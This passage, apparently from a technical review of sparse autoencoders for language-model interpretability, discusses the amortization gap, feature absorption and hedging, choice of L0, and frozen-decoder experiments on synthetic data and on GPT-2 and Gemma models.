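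The proof uses the matrix WD, where W holds the encoder's rows. Its entry in row i and column j is latent i's pre-activation when feature j alone is present at strength 1. For the codes to be correct, each diagonal entry must be 1, and the others must be zero or negative so that the ReLU sets them to zero. Suppose features i and j occur together, each at strength 1. The encoder is linear before the ReLU, so latent i's pre-activation is the sum of its pre-activations for the two features. This sum must still be 1, so the entry for feature j must be zero. Every pair can occur, so WD must be the N-by-N identity matrix, which has rank N. But D maps into only M dimensions, so WD has rank at most M, which is less than N, a contradiction.

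In the example with three directions, latent 1's encoder row would need to give a reading of 1 for d₁ and 0 for d₂ and d₃. The directions add up to zero, so their readings must too, and no row can meet all three requirements.

O'Neill and colleagues note that the result also holds with biases. A latent has to output 1 when its feature has strength 1 and 2 when its feature has strength 2, so it can't add a nonzero constant.

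TopK is harder to analyze because it is not elementwise, so whether a latent stays active depends on the readings of the others. O'Neill and colleagues write their proof for ReLU and leave TopK SAEs to future work. However, the rank argument appears to extend to TopK, because TopK leaves the linear readings of the latents it keeps unchanged. Suppose latent i must exactly equal the strength of feature i whenever features i and j are both active, whatever their strengths. Its reading for feature j must then be zero, and if this holds for every pair, WD is again the identity. The same reasoning applies to JumpReLU.

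This extension concerns exact strengths, and TopK may still select the right latents. In the example, the tied readings are −0.5, 2.5 and −2, so a TopK encoder with k = 2 correctly selects latents 1 and 2, even though −0.5 is a useless estimate of feature 1's true strength of 1. A least-squares refit on those two latents would recover the code (1, 3, 0).

### All combinations and typical combinations

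The theorem shows that a single-pass encoder must fail on some codes, but not how many or how badly. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier proofs that shallow autoencoders can recover sparse codes. Those proofs assume that the encoder starts close to the true dictionary and that the codes come from a particular random distribution. Under these assumptions, the encoder finds the right active features with high probability, but it can still fail on codes that are rare under that distribution. The theorem also does not apply to multi-layer encoders or iterative algorithms.

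Because training favors common combinations, an encoder could be nearly optimal on its training data and fail on new combinations of the same features. This is an inference from the theorem, which does not cover domain shift, but the three directions show that such a failure is possible.

Suppose features 1 and 2 occur alone or together in the training data, at any strengths, and feature 3 occurs only alone. The proof now requires only that encoder row 1 give zero on feature 2 and row 2 give zero on feature 1. A single-pass encoder can satisfy this. The rows (1, 0.58), (0, 1.15) and (−0.5, −0.87), followed by ReLU, give the exact code for every training activation. The table shows the results for other pairs.

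| Features present, each at strength 1 | In the training data? | Encoder's code | Code from per-sample inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | Yes | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 1 and 2 | Yes | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 1 and 3 | No | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 2 and 3 | No | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1, 1) |

When features 1 and 3 occur together, the encoder misses feature 1 and halves feature 3. Its squared error is 0.75, while per-sample inference with a negligible penalty has an error close to zero. A purely compositional shift therefore raises the gap from zero to a large value, even though the dictionary remains correct. Changing only how often the training combinations occur would leave the gap at zero here, because the encoder is exact on each of them. A real encoder is exact on few combinations, so changes in frequency can also affect its gap.

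### Measuring the gap with known features

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data in which each 8-dimensional activation had 3 of 16 features active. Under three conditions, they compared the SAE's encoder with per-sample inference and with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an encoder with at least one extra layer of hidden units.

In one condition, the encoders learned directly from the true codes, so a poor dictionary could not reduce their accuracy. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder did. With 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, the difference was slightly larger.

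In the known-dictionary condition, O'Neill and colleagues fixed the decoder to the true directions and trained only the encoders. The MLPs reached an MCC nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE's encoder did. Per-sample inference, starting from the SAE's codes, reached the highest MCC, but that was still only around 0.75. They used a simple gradient method as their solver, and acknowledge that they may have underestimated what per-sample inference can do.

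In the fully unsupervised condition, each method learned its own dictionary from 1,024 activations and was tested on another 1,024. Per-sample inference on the SAE's learned dictionary reached about the same MCC as the SAE's encoder. Sparse coding, which also uses per-sample inference during training, did more than 10 percent better than the other methods. The dictionaries learned by sparse coding and the MLP were both about 10 percent closer to the true one than the SAE's was.

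Keeping the decoder and replacing the encoder helped when the dictionary was correct, but made little difference when the SAE had learned the dictionary itself. The weak encoder seems to have led the SAE to learn worse dictionary columns during training, which a better solver cannot fix afterwards. However, the training set was very small, and an SAE with more data might learn a better dictionary.

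O'Neill and colleagues repeated the experiments with features that occurred at very unequal frequencies, which is closer to what researchers expect in language models. The best MCC with a known dictionary rose to about 0.85. In the unsupervised condition, it fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. So unequal frequencies made it easier to find codes for a correct dictionary, but harder to learn the dictionary.

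### Stronger encoders on GPT-2

In the same paper, O'Neill and colleagues also tested stronger encoders on a language model. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text. One had an ordinary SAE encoder, another had an MLP encoder, and the third used the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a form of per-sample inference, with 100 steps for each batch.

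To measure interpretability, they picked 500 latents from each dictionary. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent from the tokens that activated it most and the output words it promoted. A second instance of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of actual activations that were predicted.

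| Encoder | Normalized reconstruction error | Average active latents | Latents that never fire | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | 18.6, ignoring tiny values | None | About 0.6 |

The MLP's result counts against the view that only a simple encoder finds interpretable latents. Bricken and colleagues worry about overly powerful inference, but O'Neill and colleagues reply that a model's activations result from many rounds of computation, so limiting the encoder to one linear step is too restrictive.

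The comparison is weaker evidence about the amortization gap, because each encoder was trained with its own decoder and the MLP may have learned a better dictionary. The LCA dictionary, which relied on per-sample inference, scored no better than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues think this is probably because that dictionary was poorly trained. They also wrote the explanations using only each latent's strongest activations, so we can learn little from the scores about weak activations, where the choice of inference method may matter more.

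### Replacing the encoders of trained SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already run the frozen-decoder test in early 2024, as Lewis Smith describes in his part of the team's notes. The team used SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, with gradient pursuit as the solver. At a given number of active latents, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the language model's loss than the original encoders did. Random dictionaries of the same size performed very badly with the same solver, so the improvement depended largely on the trained columns.

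The test also showed that an SAE's own encoder can be a poor guide to the quality of its dictionary. The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99, and it beat dictionaries from sparser SAEs even when gradient pursuit could use only a few latents. The team found a similar pattern when they used the original encoder and kept only its largest outputs. An SAE trained with about 100 active latents and then cut to 20 recovered more loss than one trained to use 20.

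Rajamanoharan and colleagues repeated the test with gated SAEs, which use separate scales and biases to decide whether a latent is active and to estimate its strength. Applying the sparsity penalty only to the decision avoids shrinkage. Gradient pursuit improved on the gated encoders much less than on the ordinary ones. A gap remained after they rescaled and shifted the ordinary SAE's strengths to correct for shrinkage, so shrinkage alone did not explain the difference. The best ordinary dictionary, from the SAE with an L0 of about 99, was nearly as good as the best gated one, which had been trained to be much sparser. They caution that ordinary SAEs have many weakly active latents, which inflate L0 and may exaggerate the advantage of training with a high L0.

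More recent SAEs seem to gain less from a better solver. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) applied gradient pursuit to Gemma Scope SAEs with an L0 of about 60, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each activation, they allowed the solver the same number of latents as the encoder had used. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 percent. They do not specify whether this is a share of the unexplained variance or percentage points of the total. If it is a share, at least 95 percent of the error remained with the new solver.

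The small improvement fits the result for gated SAEs. Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that a gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder when its two parts share row directions.

Engels and colleagues also split the SAE's error into a linear part, which a linear map can predict from the activation, and a nonlinear remainder. Gradient pursuit left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They suggest that gradient pursuit mainly corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage, since Gemma Scope reconstructions are still about 10 percent shorter than the original activations.

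A larger dictionary may not remove the nonlinear part of the error either. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, this part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew at fixed L0. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. They conclude that the nonlinear error probably contains fewer undiscovered features. If so, some of an SAE's error comes from structure that a sparse sum of directions cannot capture, rather than from its encoder or missing decoder columns.

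Codes with similar reconstruction error can still differ greatly, because overlapping decoder columns allow different sets of latents to reconstruct an activation almost equally well. In the DeepMind notes, Smith compared gradient pursuit with the encoder on one interpretable latent from an SAE with an L0 of about 40. The two methods agreed closely when the feature was strongly present, but their weak activations were barely correlated. He could not tell whether those weak activations were noise or real signs of the feature. This disagreement matters more for detection than a few percent of reconstruction error, since a user may want to find a feature even when it is faint.

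None of these experiments changed the domain. O'Neill and colleagues tested their synthetic-data SAEs on new samples from the same generator, and the tests on trained language models used general text. The 3 to 5 percent improvement is therefore a baseline for the same test in a new domain, such as medical or legal text.

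## Feature absorption and hedging: how training data shapes both halves

Per-sample inference uses a fixed dictionary. But an SAE learns its decoder columns from the same data as its encoder rows, and features that occur together in that data can be mixed in the columns. This happens in two known ways. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs where a more specific latent fires, and the specific latent's column also includes the general direction. In feature hedging, a latent's column mixes in a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

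### The first-letter task

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered absorption while checking whether SAEs have latents for the letter a word starts with. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word's token. They used these activations to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction, for each letter. In every Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, they then compared each probe with the latent whose encoder row was closest to it in direction.

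No SAE's latents classified the letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the latents rarely fired on wrong letters but missed many correct cases. In SAEs with a high L0, it was the other way around.

One SAE in layer 3 had a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81. This latent did not fire on the token "short", even though the probe for S classified that token correctly. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent would have.

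To test whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to those of the other letters. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect, which disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, one SAE had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". A user can easily find both and combine them. Absorption is harder to notice, because nothing about a "starts with S" latent indicates that it doesn't fire on "short".

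The absorption rate is deliberately strict. Chanin and colleagues first identify the main latent or latents for a letter, then look for tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of those latents fire. Such a token counts as absorbed if one other latent affects the model's answer far more than the rest and is at least slightly aligned with the probe. The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It probably understates the problem, because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17, because after that layer the model moves the information about the letter to a different token position.

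They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs and varied widely between letters. The benchmark suite SAEBench has its own absorption score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this score with ten tokens that start with S. If the main latent misses three of them and other latents compensate, the score is 30 percent.

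### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let g be the direction of a general feature and s the direction of a specific one, at right angles and each of length 1. The specific feature occurs only together with the general one, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". In their proof, Chanin and colleagues give the two latents these weights, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

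| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| General | g − δs | g |
| Specific | s | s + δg |

If only the general feature is present, the code is (1, 0). If both are present, the code is (1 − δ, 1) and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)g + s + δg = g + s, which is perfect for every δ. The total strength when both features are present is 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty falls as δ rises, and training favors full absorption. This is still true if the specific latent's column is scaled to length 1, because its strength at full absorption is then about 1.41, which is less than 2.

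Absorption changes both halves of the SAE. The general latent's encoder row becomes g − s, which gives a reading of 0 when both features are present, and the specific latent's decoder column includes the general direction. The −s term in the encoder row cancels a correct reading of the general feature. The row resembles one that cancels interference, but the directions g and s don't overlap, so there is no interference to cancel.

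Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy model with four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the SAE learned the absorption pattern for those two and still recovered the others. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents also showed absorption, even though its loss doesn't penalize activation strength. Representing two features with one latent lets this SAE use another latent elsewhere.

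Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, the SAE still folded its direction into the specific latent, but used the general latent to correct the difference. With both features at strength 1, the general latent fired at only 0.22, and it did not fire at all when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. In another run, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time, absorption was weaker, and the general latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present. The amount of mixing in the columns therefore depends on how strictly one feature implies the other in the training data.

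*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome: the dictionary keeps one shared direction for a family of features, such as fruit, and loses the distinct directions for apple and banana. In its model, k members of the family are active at once, and the distinct part of each has size α. The representation with the lower loss switches at a sparsity penalty of α²k/(k − 1). Since k and α describe the data, here too the training data influence which columns an SAE learns.

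### A domain shift that needs no change in weights

Suppose a "starts with S" latent fires on every word that starts with S except "short" and a few other absorbed words. If the absorbed words make up 5 percent of the feature's occurrences in the training data, the latent's recall there is 95 percent. If they make up 60 percent of the occurrences in articles about short selling, recall falls to 40 percent on those articles.

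Only the frequency of certain words has changed; the model and the SAE are the same. Recall could also rise, and it would be 100 percent in a domain without the absorbed words. These figures are calculated rather than measured. Chanin and colleagues measured missed detections on held-out tokens from the same vocabulary, with the same kind of prompt, so the drop in a new domain is inferred from their results.

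Per-sample inference on the same dictionary makes the same mistake. With full absorption, the columns are g and g + s, with strengths z₁ and z₂. Reconstructing g + s exactly requires z₁ + z₂ = 1 for the general direction g and z₂ = 1 for the specific direction s. Therefore z₁ = 0, and the general latent is inactive. The table compares the codes from both methods, with the general latent's strength first and a negligible sparsity penalty.

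| Features present | True strengths | Encoder's code | Code from per-sample inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Specific only | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |

A larger dictionary might also have a clean column for s. The general latent and the clean specific latent would then form a second exact code when both are active. But its total strength would be 2, compared with 1.41 for the absorbing latent alone with its column scaled to length 1. A sparse solver would choose the absorbing latent, so adding the correct column would not restore detection.

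In the row with both features, the encoder finds the best sparse code. The amortization gap and the reconstruction error are both zero, so neither would reveal the missed detection. Finding it requires labels or a probe trained on labels.

In the last row of the table, the specific feature occurs without the general one, which cannot happen if the specific feature always implies the general one. But the two may be nested in the training data only because of which texts someone collected, and may occur separately elsewhere. When s occurs alone, the encoder's code reconstructs it as g + s, adding a general feature that isn't there, with a squared error of 1. Per-sample inference halves the error but cannot remove it, because the dictionary has no column for s alone.

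The general latent's decoder column is still correct in this example. The inner product of g with the activation g + s is 1, so projecting the activation onto this column would detect the general feature on "short", as a linear probe can. This supports part of the case for the decoder, since the column still has the right direction even where the latent fails. However, this projection is a tied encoder, so when features overlap it suffers from the interference that sparse inference is meant to remove.

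Absorption could also interfere with attempts to edit a model. In an absorbed case, the direction comes from the specific latent, so setting the general latent to zero has no effect. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma-2-2B reported by turning off the original letter's latent and turning on another letter's latent. The edit worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption could explain some of these failures, but Chanin and colleagues did not test this.

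### Hedging as a regression

Absorption requires both features to have their own latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies what happens when the SAE is too narrow and only one of two correlated features has a latent.

Least squares shows why the other feature gets into the decoder. Let feature A have a latent that fires at strength 1 whenever A is present, and let feature B have none. Both occur at strength 1, with directions a and b at right angles. When A is absent, the best reconstruction is the average activation without A, so the decoder's bias learns this average. When A is present, the best reconstruction is the average activation with A. The column has to supply the difference between the two averages:

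bias = P(B | not A) b

column = a + [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] b

Suppose B accompanies A in 30 percent of A's occurrences and never appears elsewhere. Training then produces the column a + 0.3b instead of the correct column a, because the mixed column lowers the average squared error on activations that contain A from 0.30 to 0.21. In a domain where B never occurs, the mixed column has an error of 0.09, whereas the correct column would have none.

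Steering with this column in the new domain still adds 0.3 units of b for every unit of a. Replacing the encoder doesn't help, because steering doesn't use it. Like the best encoder row, and unlike a true feature direction, the column depends on how often features occurred together in training.

The toy experiments in *Feature Hedging* agree with the formula. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on two features at right angles:

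- When the features were independent, the latent learned feature 1 correctly, while the decoder's bias learned feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency.
- When feature 2 occurred in 20 percent of feature 1's occurrences and never without it, the latent mixed in feature 2 at about a quarter of the strength of feature 1.
- When feature 2 was twice as likely to occur without feature 1 as with it, the latent mixed in a negative amount of feature 2.

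The formula predicts 0.2 for the second case rather than the measured quarter because it assumes that the latent's strength doesn't depend on feature 2. In the experiment, the encoder row also included feature 2, so the latent fired more strongly when both features were present, and those activations had more influence on the decoder column. The best single direction for that data has 0.24 parts of feature 2 for each part of feature 1, which is close to the measured value. The same calculation for the 30 percent example gives a + 0.37b instead of a + 0.3b. Hedging therefore affects the encoder and decoder in similar ways, while absorption affects them differently.

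The first case matters for domain shift even though its column is correct. A bias that contains 0.2b adds the same amount of feature 2 to every reconstruction, and that amount becomes wrong when feature 2 gets more or less common.

A stronger sparsity penalty prevented hedging when the positive correlation was weak, but not when feature 2 implied feature 1 or when the correlation was negative. Giving the SAE a second latent removed the mixing in the correlated cases. When feature 2 implies feature 1, a second latent leads to absorption instead.

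### Hedging in language-model SAEs

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding latents. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made an extended version with 64 more latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If an old decoder column contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the column should lose that part. Their "hedging degree" is how much the old columns differ between the two versions along the directions of the new columns, minus the amount expected for random directions. They used decoder columns because absorption changes the general latent's encoder row but not its decoder column, so absorption would not affect the measure.

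Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even the widest had some. Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be normal because language models probably have more features than any current SAE has latents.

In one case they added a single latent, which came to respond to CSS files linked from web pages. The existing latent whose decoder column lost the most of this new direction responded to "rel", an attribute that HTML uses mainly to link CSS. Before the change, steering with the "rel" column would presumably have pushed the model toward CSS too, even on pages that use "rel" for something else. The experiment did not test this, since it measured changes in the columns on general text, not their effects in another domain.

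### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if its L0, the average number of latents active per input, is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five orthogonal features, of which two were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the features perfectly. Another SAE started from the correct solution but was trained with an L0 of 1.8, and its decoder columns moved away from that solution. Four of the features were correlated with the fifth, and each of their columns gained a component of the fifth with the same sign as the correlation.

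A simple version of their proof allows only one active latent. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone in 40 percent of activations, both features occur together in another 40 percent, and neither occurs in the rest. If the two decoder columns point along the two features, the SAE must omit one feature whenever both are present, and its mean squared error is 0.4. Keeping the second column fixed and turning the first about 32 degrees toward feature 2 reduces the error to about 0.15. If the second column can move too, the error falls to zero through absorption, where the first column points along feature 1 and the second points halfway between the two features.

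A larger test used 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, whereas an SAE built from the true directions had 4.88 at the same L0. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary. An L0 of 5 damaged every latent. An L0 of 18 also led to mixed columns, but many latents were still correct. The SAE still learned the correct features when L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, but not when L0 was raised from 2 to 11, because it never fully recovered from the bad start.

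This may help explain why the sparser SAEs had worse dictionaries in Google DeepMind's frozen-decoder test.

To find a suitable L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns. Columns are more similar when the same features are mixed into them, and in the toy model the average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell much below 200. In a separate test, small sets of latents also classified text best when L0 was near 200. They note that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. However, the measure sometimes stays almost flat over a wide range, so it is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one.

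They suspect that a low L0 contributes to the disappointing results of steering with SAEs. Steering with a mixed column pushes the model toward several features at once, possibly in combinations that never occur. Subtracting a feature may not correspond to anything meaningful. They did not test this with steering experiments.

### Architectures meant to reduce absorption

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-studied remedy for absorption. They are trained on the summed losses of several nested dictionaries. The first 128 latents might have to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 512, and so on. If the latent for "short" lies outside the smallest dictionary, that dictionary can reconstruct the "starts with S" part of the activation only if the general "starts with S" latent fires. In a toy model from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard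 SAE's general latent did not fire when a specific feature was present, while the Matryoshka SAE avoided this problem.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes the SAEBench results on Gemma-2-2B as showing that Matryoshka SAEs have substantially less absorption than other architectures and competitive reconstruction. It adds that nested training does not guarantee that separate runs learn the same features.

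However, the nested losses increase hedging, because the inner dictionaries are very narrow SAEs whose columns mix in the specific features that they have no latents for. Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave each nested loss its own weight. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, an inner weight of 0.25 almost canceled both faults.

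In experiments on Gemma-2-2B, each dictionary's weight was set to a fixed multiple of the next larger one's. With a multiple of about 0.75, the nested SAE did better than either a standard SAE or an ordinary nested one on most tests, and still scored well on absorption. Features differ in how often they occur together, so no single setting is likely to suit all of them, and the best weights depend on the training data.

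Less absorption does not guarantee accurate columns. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a large synthetic data set with correlated and nested features whose true directions are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used it to compare four architectures by the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest learned column. Matryoshka SAEs scored lowest, with 0.31 at 20 active latents and 0.38 at 100, while TopK SAEs reached 0.64 and 0.83. A nested dictionary may therefore not be better for steering, even if its general latents have fewer gaps.

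Another approach is to train with a different encoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) trains an SAE whose encoder is matching pursuit. This suits nested features, because the SAE can represent the general feature first and then encode what remains. But using matching pursuit on a dictionary that has already absorbed a feature would not help. With columns of length 1, the activation g + s has an inner product of 1.41 with the absorbing column and only 1 with g, so the algorithm picks the absorbing latent, which leaves no remainder. Any benefit must therefore come from learning different columns. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that such an SAE, trained on images of handwritten digits, built its reconstructions from coarse to fine. This is the intended order, but it does not show that general latents fire whenever they should.

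*Tree SAE* (2026) instead learns a hierarchy of features. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to the usual sparsity objective, which treats each activation separately and so doesn't encourage a latent to respond consistently across samples. It adds a term that encourages this consistency and reports significantly less absorption without worse reconstruction. The term for neighboring patches from Mencattini and colleagues targets a similar fault in images, where a latent for an object is often inactive on some patches inside the object. The term improved the recovery of known features in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, across all four kinds of SAE they tested.

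## Tests that replace the encoder and keep the decoder

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the frozen-decoder test on synthetic activations to measure how much incorrect directions in a dictionary limit an SAE. They concluded that the fault lies mainly in the dictionary, not the encoder. This finding is the main objection to the view that the decoder is the half worth keeping.

### Withholding combinations of features

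Each activation was the sum of a few feature directions, usually ten, each multiplied by a random strength between 0 and 1. The directions were random, and there were more features than dimensions. With 100 features, for example, the activations had 47 dimensions, which is enough in theory for a solver given the directions to recover the feature strengths.

The test task was to tell whether feature 1 had a strength above 0.5. In the training data, when feature 1 was present, the other nine features came from the first half of the feature list. When it was absent, all ten features could come from anywhere in the rest of the list. In the test data for new combinations, feature 1 was always present and the other nine came from the second half, so the data shifted only in which features occurred together.

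This is enough to cause errors in a linear classifier that is perfect on its training data. One example uses the earlier three directions, 120 degrees apart, but makes feature 1's direction twice as long as the others. The training data pair feature 1 with 2, and 2 with 3. A classifier that is perfect on these pairs cannot respond to feature 2, so feature 3 lowers its reading of feature 1 by half of feature 3's strength. This does no harm in training, where features 1 and 3 never occur together. When they do, the reading is z₁ − z₃/2, so the classifier misses feature 1 whenever z₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.5 + z₃/2, which happens in a quarter of cases. Every error is a missed detection, and accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent, which agrees with the formula that Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive.

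### Different codes from the same dictionary

The main experiments used ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, along with one based on matching pursuit. For each trained SAE, they computed codes in three ways:

- with the SAE's own encoder
- with FISTA, the iterative solver described earlier, on the SAE's frozen dictionary, starting from an all-zero code
- with FISTA on the same dictionary, starting from the encoder's code

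The two FISTA versions gave the same result after 100 rounds, as one would expect of an objective with a single minimum.

These codes were compared with two alternatives that use other dictionaries. DL-FISTA learns its own dictionary by alternating between computing codes with FISTA and adjusting the dictionary's columns to reduce the reconstruction error. The oracle runs FISTA with the true directions as its dictionary.

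| Dictionary | Source of the codes | MCC of the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | About 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | About 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | About 0.75 to 0.95, but 0.3 with 10,000 features |
| True directions | FISTA | At least 0.95 |

The oracle was near-perfect with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 features, so the problem is solvable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give its minimum score as 0.95 in their results but 0.83 in their conclusion. Both may be right, since the 0.95 appears in a comparison on familiar combinations and the 0.83 in a statement about new ones.

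Replacing the encoder also did not consistently improve classification accuracy on new combinations. One possible explanation was the sparsity penalty, which was 1,000 times larger in the solver than in SAE training, so the test was repeated with penalties from 0.001 to 2. With 5,000 features and the best penalty, FISTA raised the MCC of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs from about 0.25 to about 0.4. That is a large improvement, but it is only about a fifth of the difference between the encoder's score and the oracle's.

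More training data did not help the SAEs either. With 100 features, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 activations. The MCC of the ReLU and TopK SAEs' codes leveled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 activations, and that of the JumpReLU SAE's codes fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

These dictionaries were already wrong for the training data. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can have a decoder that isn't worth transferring, but it doesn't show that columns accurate in one domain fail in another.

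### Telling wrong directions from wrong latents

A low MCC could mean that the decoder's columns are wrong or that the encoder activates the wrong ones. To check the columns, Barin-Pacela and colleagues matched each one with a true direction and compared the two in angle and length. The lengths were right, and substituting the true lengths did not improve the codes. But the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 depending on the kind of SAE, or angles of roughly 71 to 22 degrees.

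The encoder test compared the set of active latents with the set of features present. Precision is the share of active latents whose feature is present, and recall is the share of present features whose latent is active. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 percent of their latents, and their precision was about 0.1. An encoder that activated every latent would also have a precision of 0.1, since ten of the 100 features are present. The TopK SAE had a precision of 0.49.

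With 5,000 features, all three did badly:

| SAE | Active latents per activation | Precision | Correct latents, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 120 | 0.009 | About 1 |
| JumpReLU | About 300 | 0.005 | About 1.5 |
| TopK | About 10 | 0.03 | About 0.3 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also kept each encoder's choice of latents and recomputed their strengths by least squares. This made the codes worse except for TopK, so wrong strengths alone don't explain the encoders' errors.

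The precision and recall scores depend on the dictionary as well as the encoder, though they are treated as measures of the encoder alone. To judge whether a latent's activations are correct, it must first be matched with a feature, which is done by comparing decoder columns with the true feature directions. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity was only 0.2 to 0.35. A latent matched this weakly may not represent that feature at all, so its apparently wrong activations may come from errors in the dictionary.

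### The TopK exception

With 100 features, the TopK SAE learned a dictionary whose average cosine similarity to the true directions was 0.93, with about 90 percent of its columns close to them. Running FISTA on this dictionary gave an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations of features, comparable to DL-FISTA.

In the experiment on training-set size, the TopK encoder's own codes had an MCC of only 0.35 to 0.45. Barin-Pacela and colleagues do not compare this score with the one obtained by replacing the encoder, and the encoder's score is for familiar combinations, which should be easier. If the comparison is fair, replacing the encoder roughly doubled the MCC in the one case where the dictionary was good.

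The TopK decoder was also a useful starting point for DL-FISTA, which raised the MCC from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds of dictionary updates. Starting from random columns, DL-FISTA began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. With the ReLU or JumpReLU decoder, it needed 20 to 50 fewer rounds than with random columns. The SAE and random starts led to the same final score, so these SAE dictionaries were not stuck in a bad solution. A user with a flawed dictionary and some activations could therefore try repairing the columns instead of starting again.

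This advantage disappeared with 5,000 features or more, where no method learned a good dictionary. Even DL-FISTA's columns had an average cosine of only about 0.25. (For TopK the evidence conflicts: one figure caption puts its cosine above 0.9 at every scale, while the accompanying text has the advantage vanish.)

The size of the training set may explain much of this failure. The scaling experiments used 5,000 activations with ten features each, so the average feature occurred only ten times when there were 5,000 features, compared with 500 times when there were 100. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only in the 100-feature case, so their results don't show whether SAEs with thousands of features would learn better columns from more data.

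### Familiar and new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues write in their main text that replacing the encoder "does not meaningfully improve recovery". In an appendix on scaling the number of features, they write that FISTA on the frozen dictionaries "consistently" improved on the SAEs' own codes, most of all on new combinations. Both statements can be true if the gains were consistent but small compared with the gap to the oracle.

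The appendix result is the more relevant of the two to domain shift because it reports a gap between encoder and solver that widens on new data. The appendix does not give the size of the gap, so the result is only weak evidence for the encoder half of the hypothesis.

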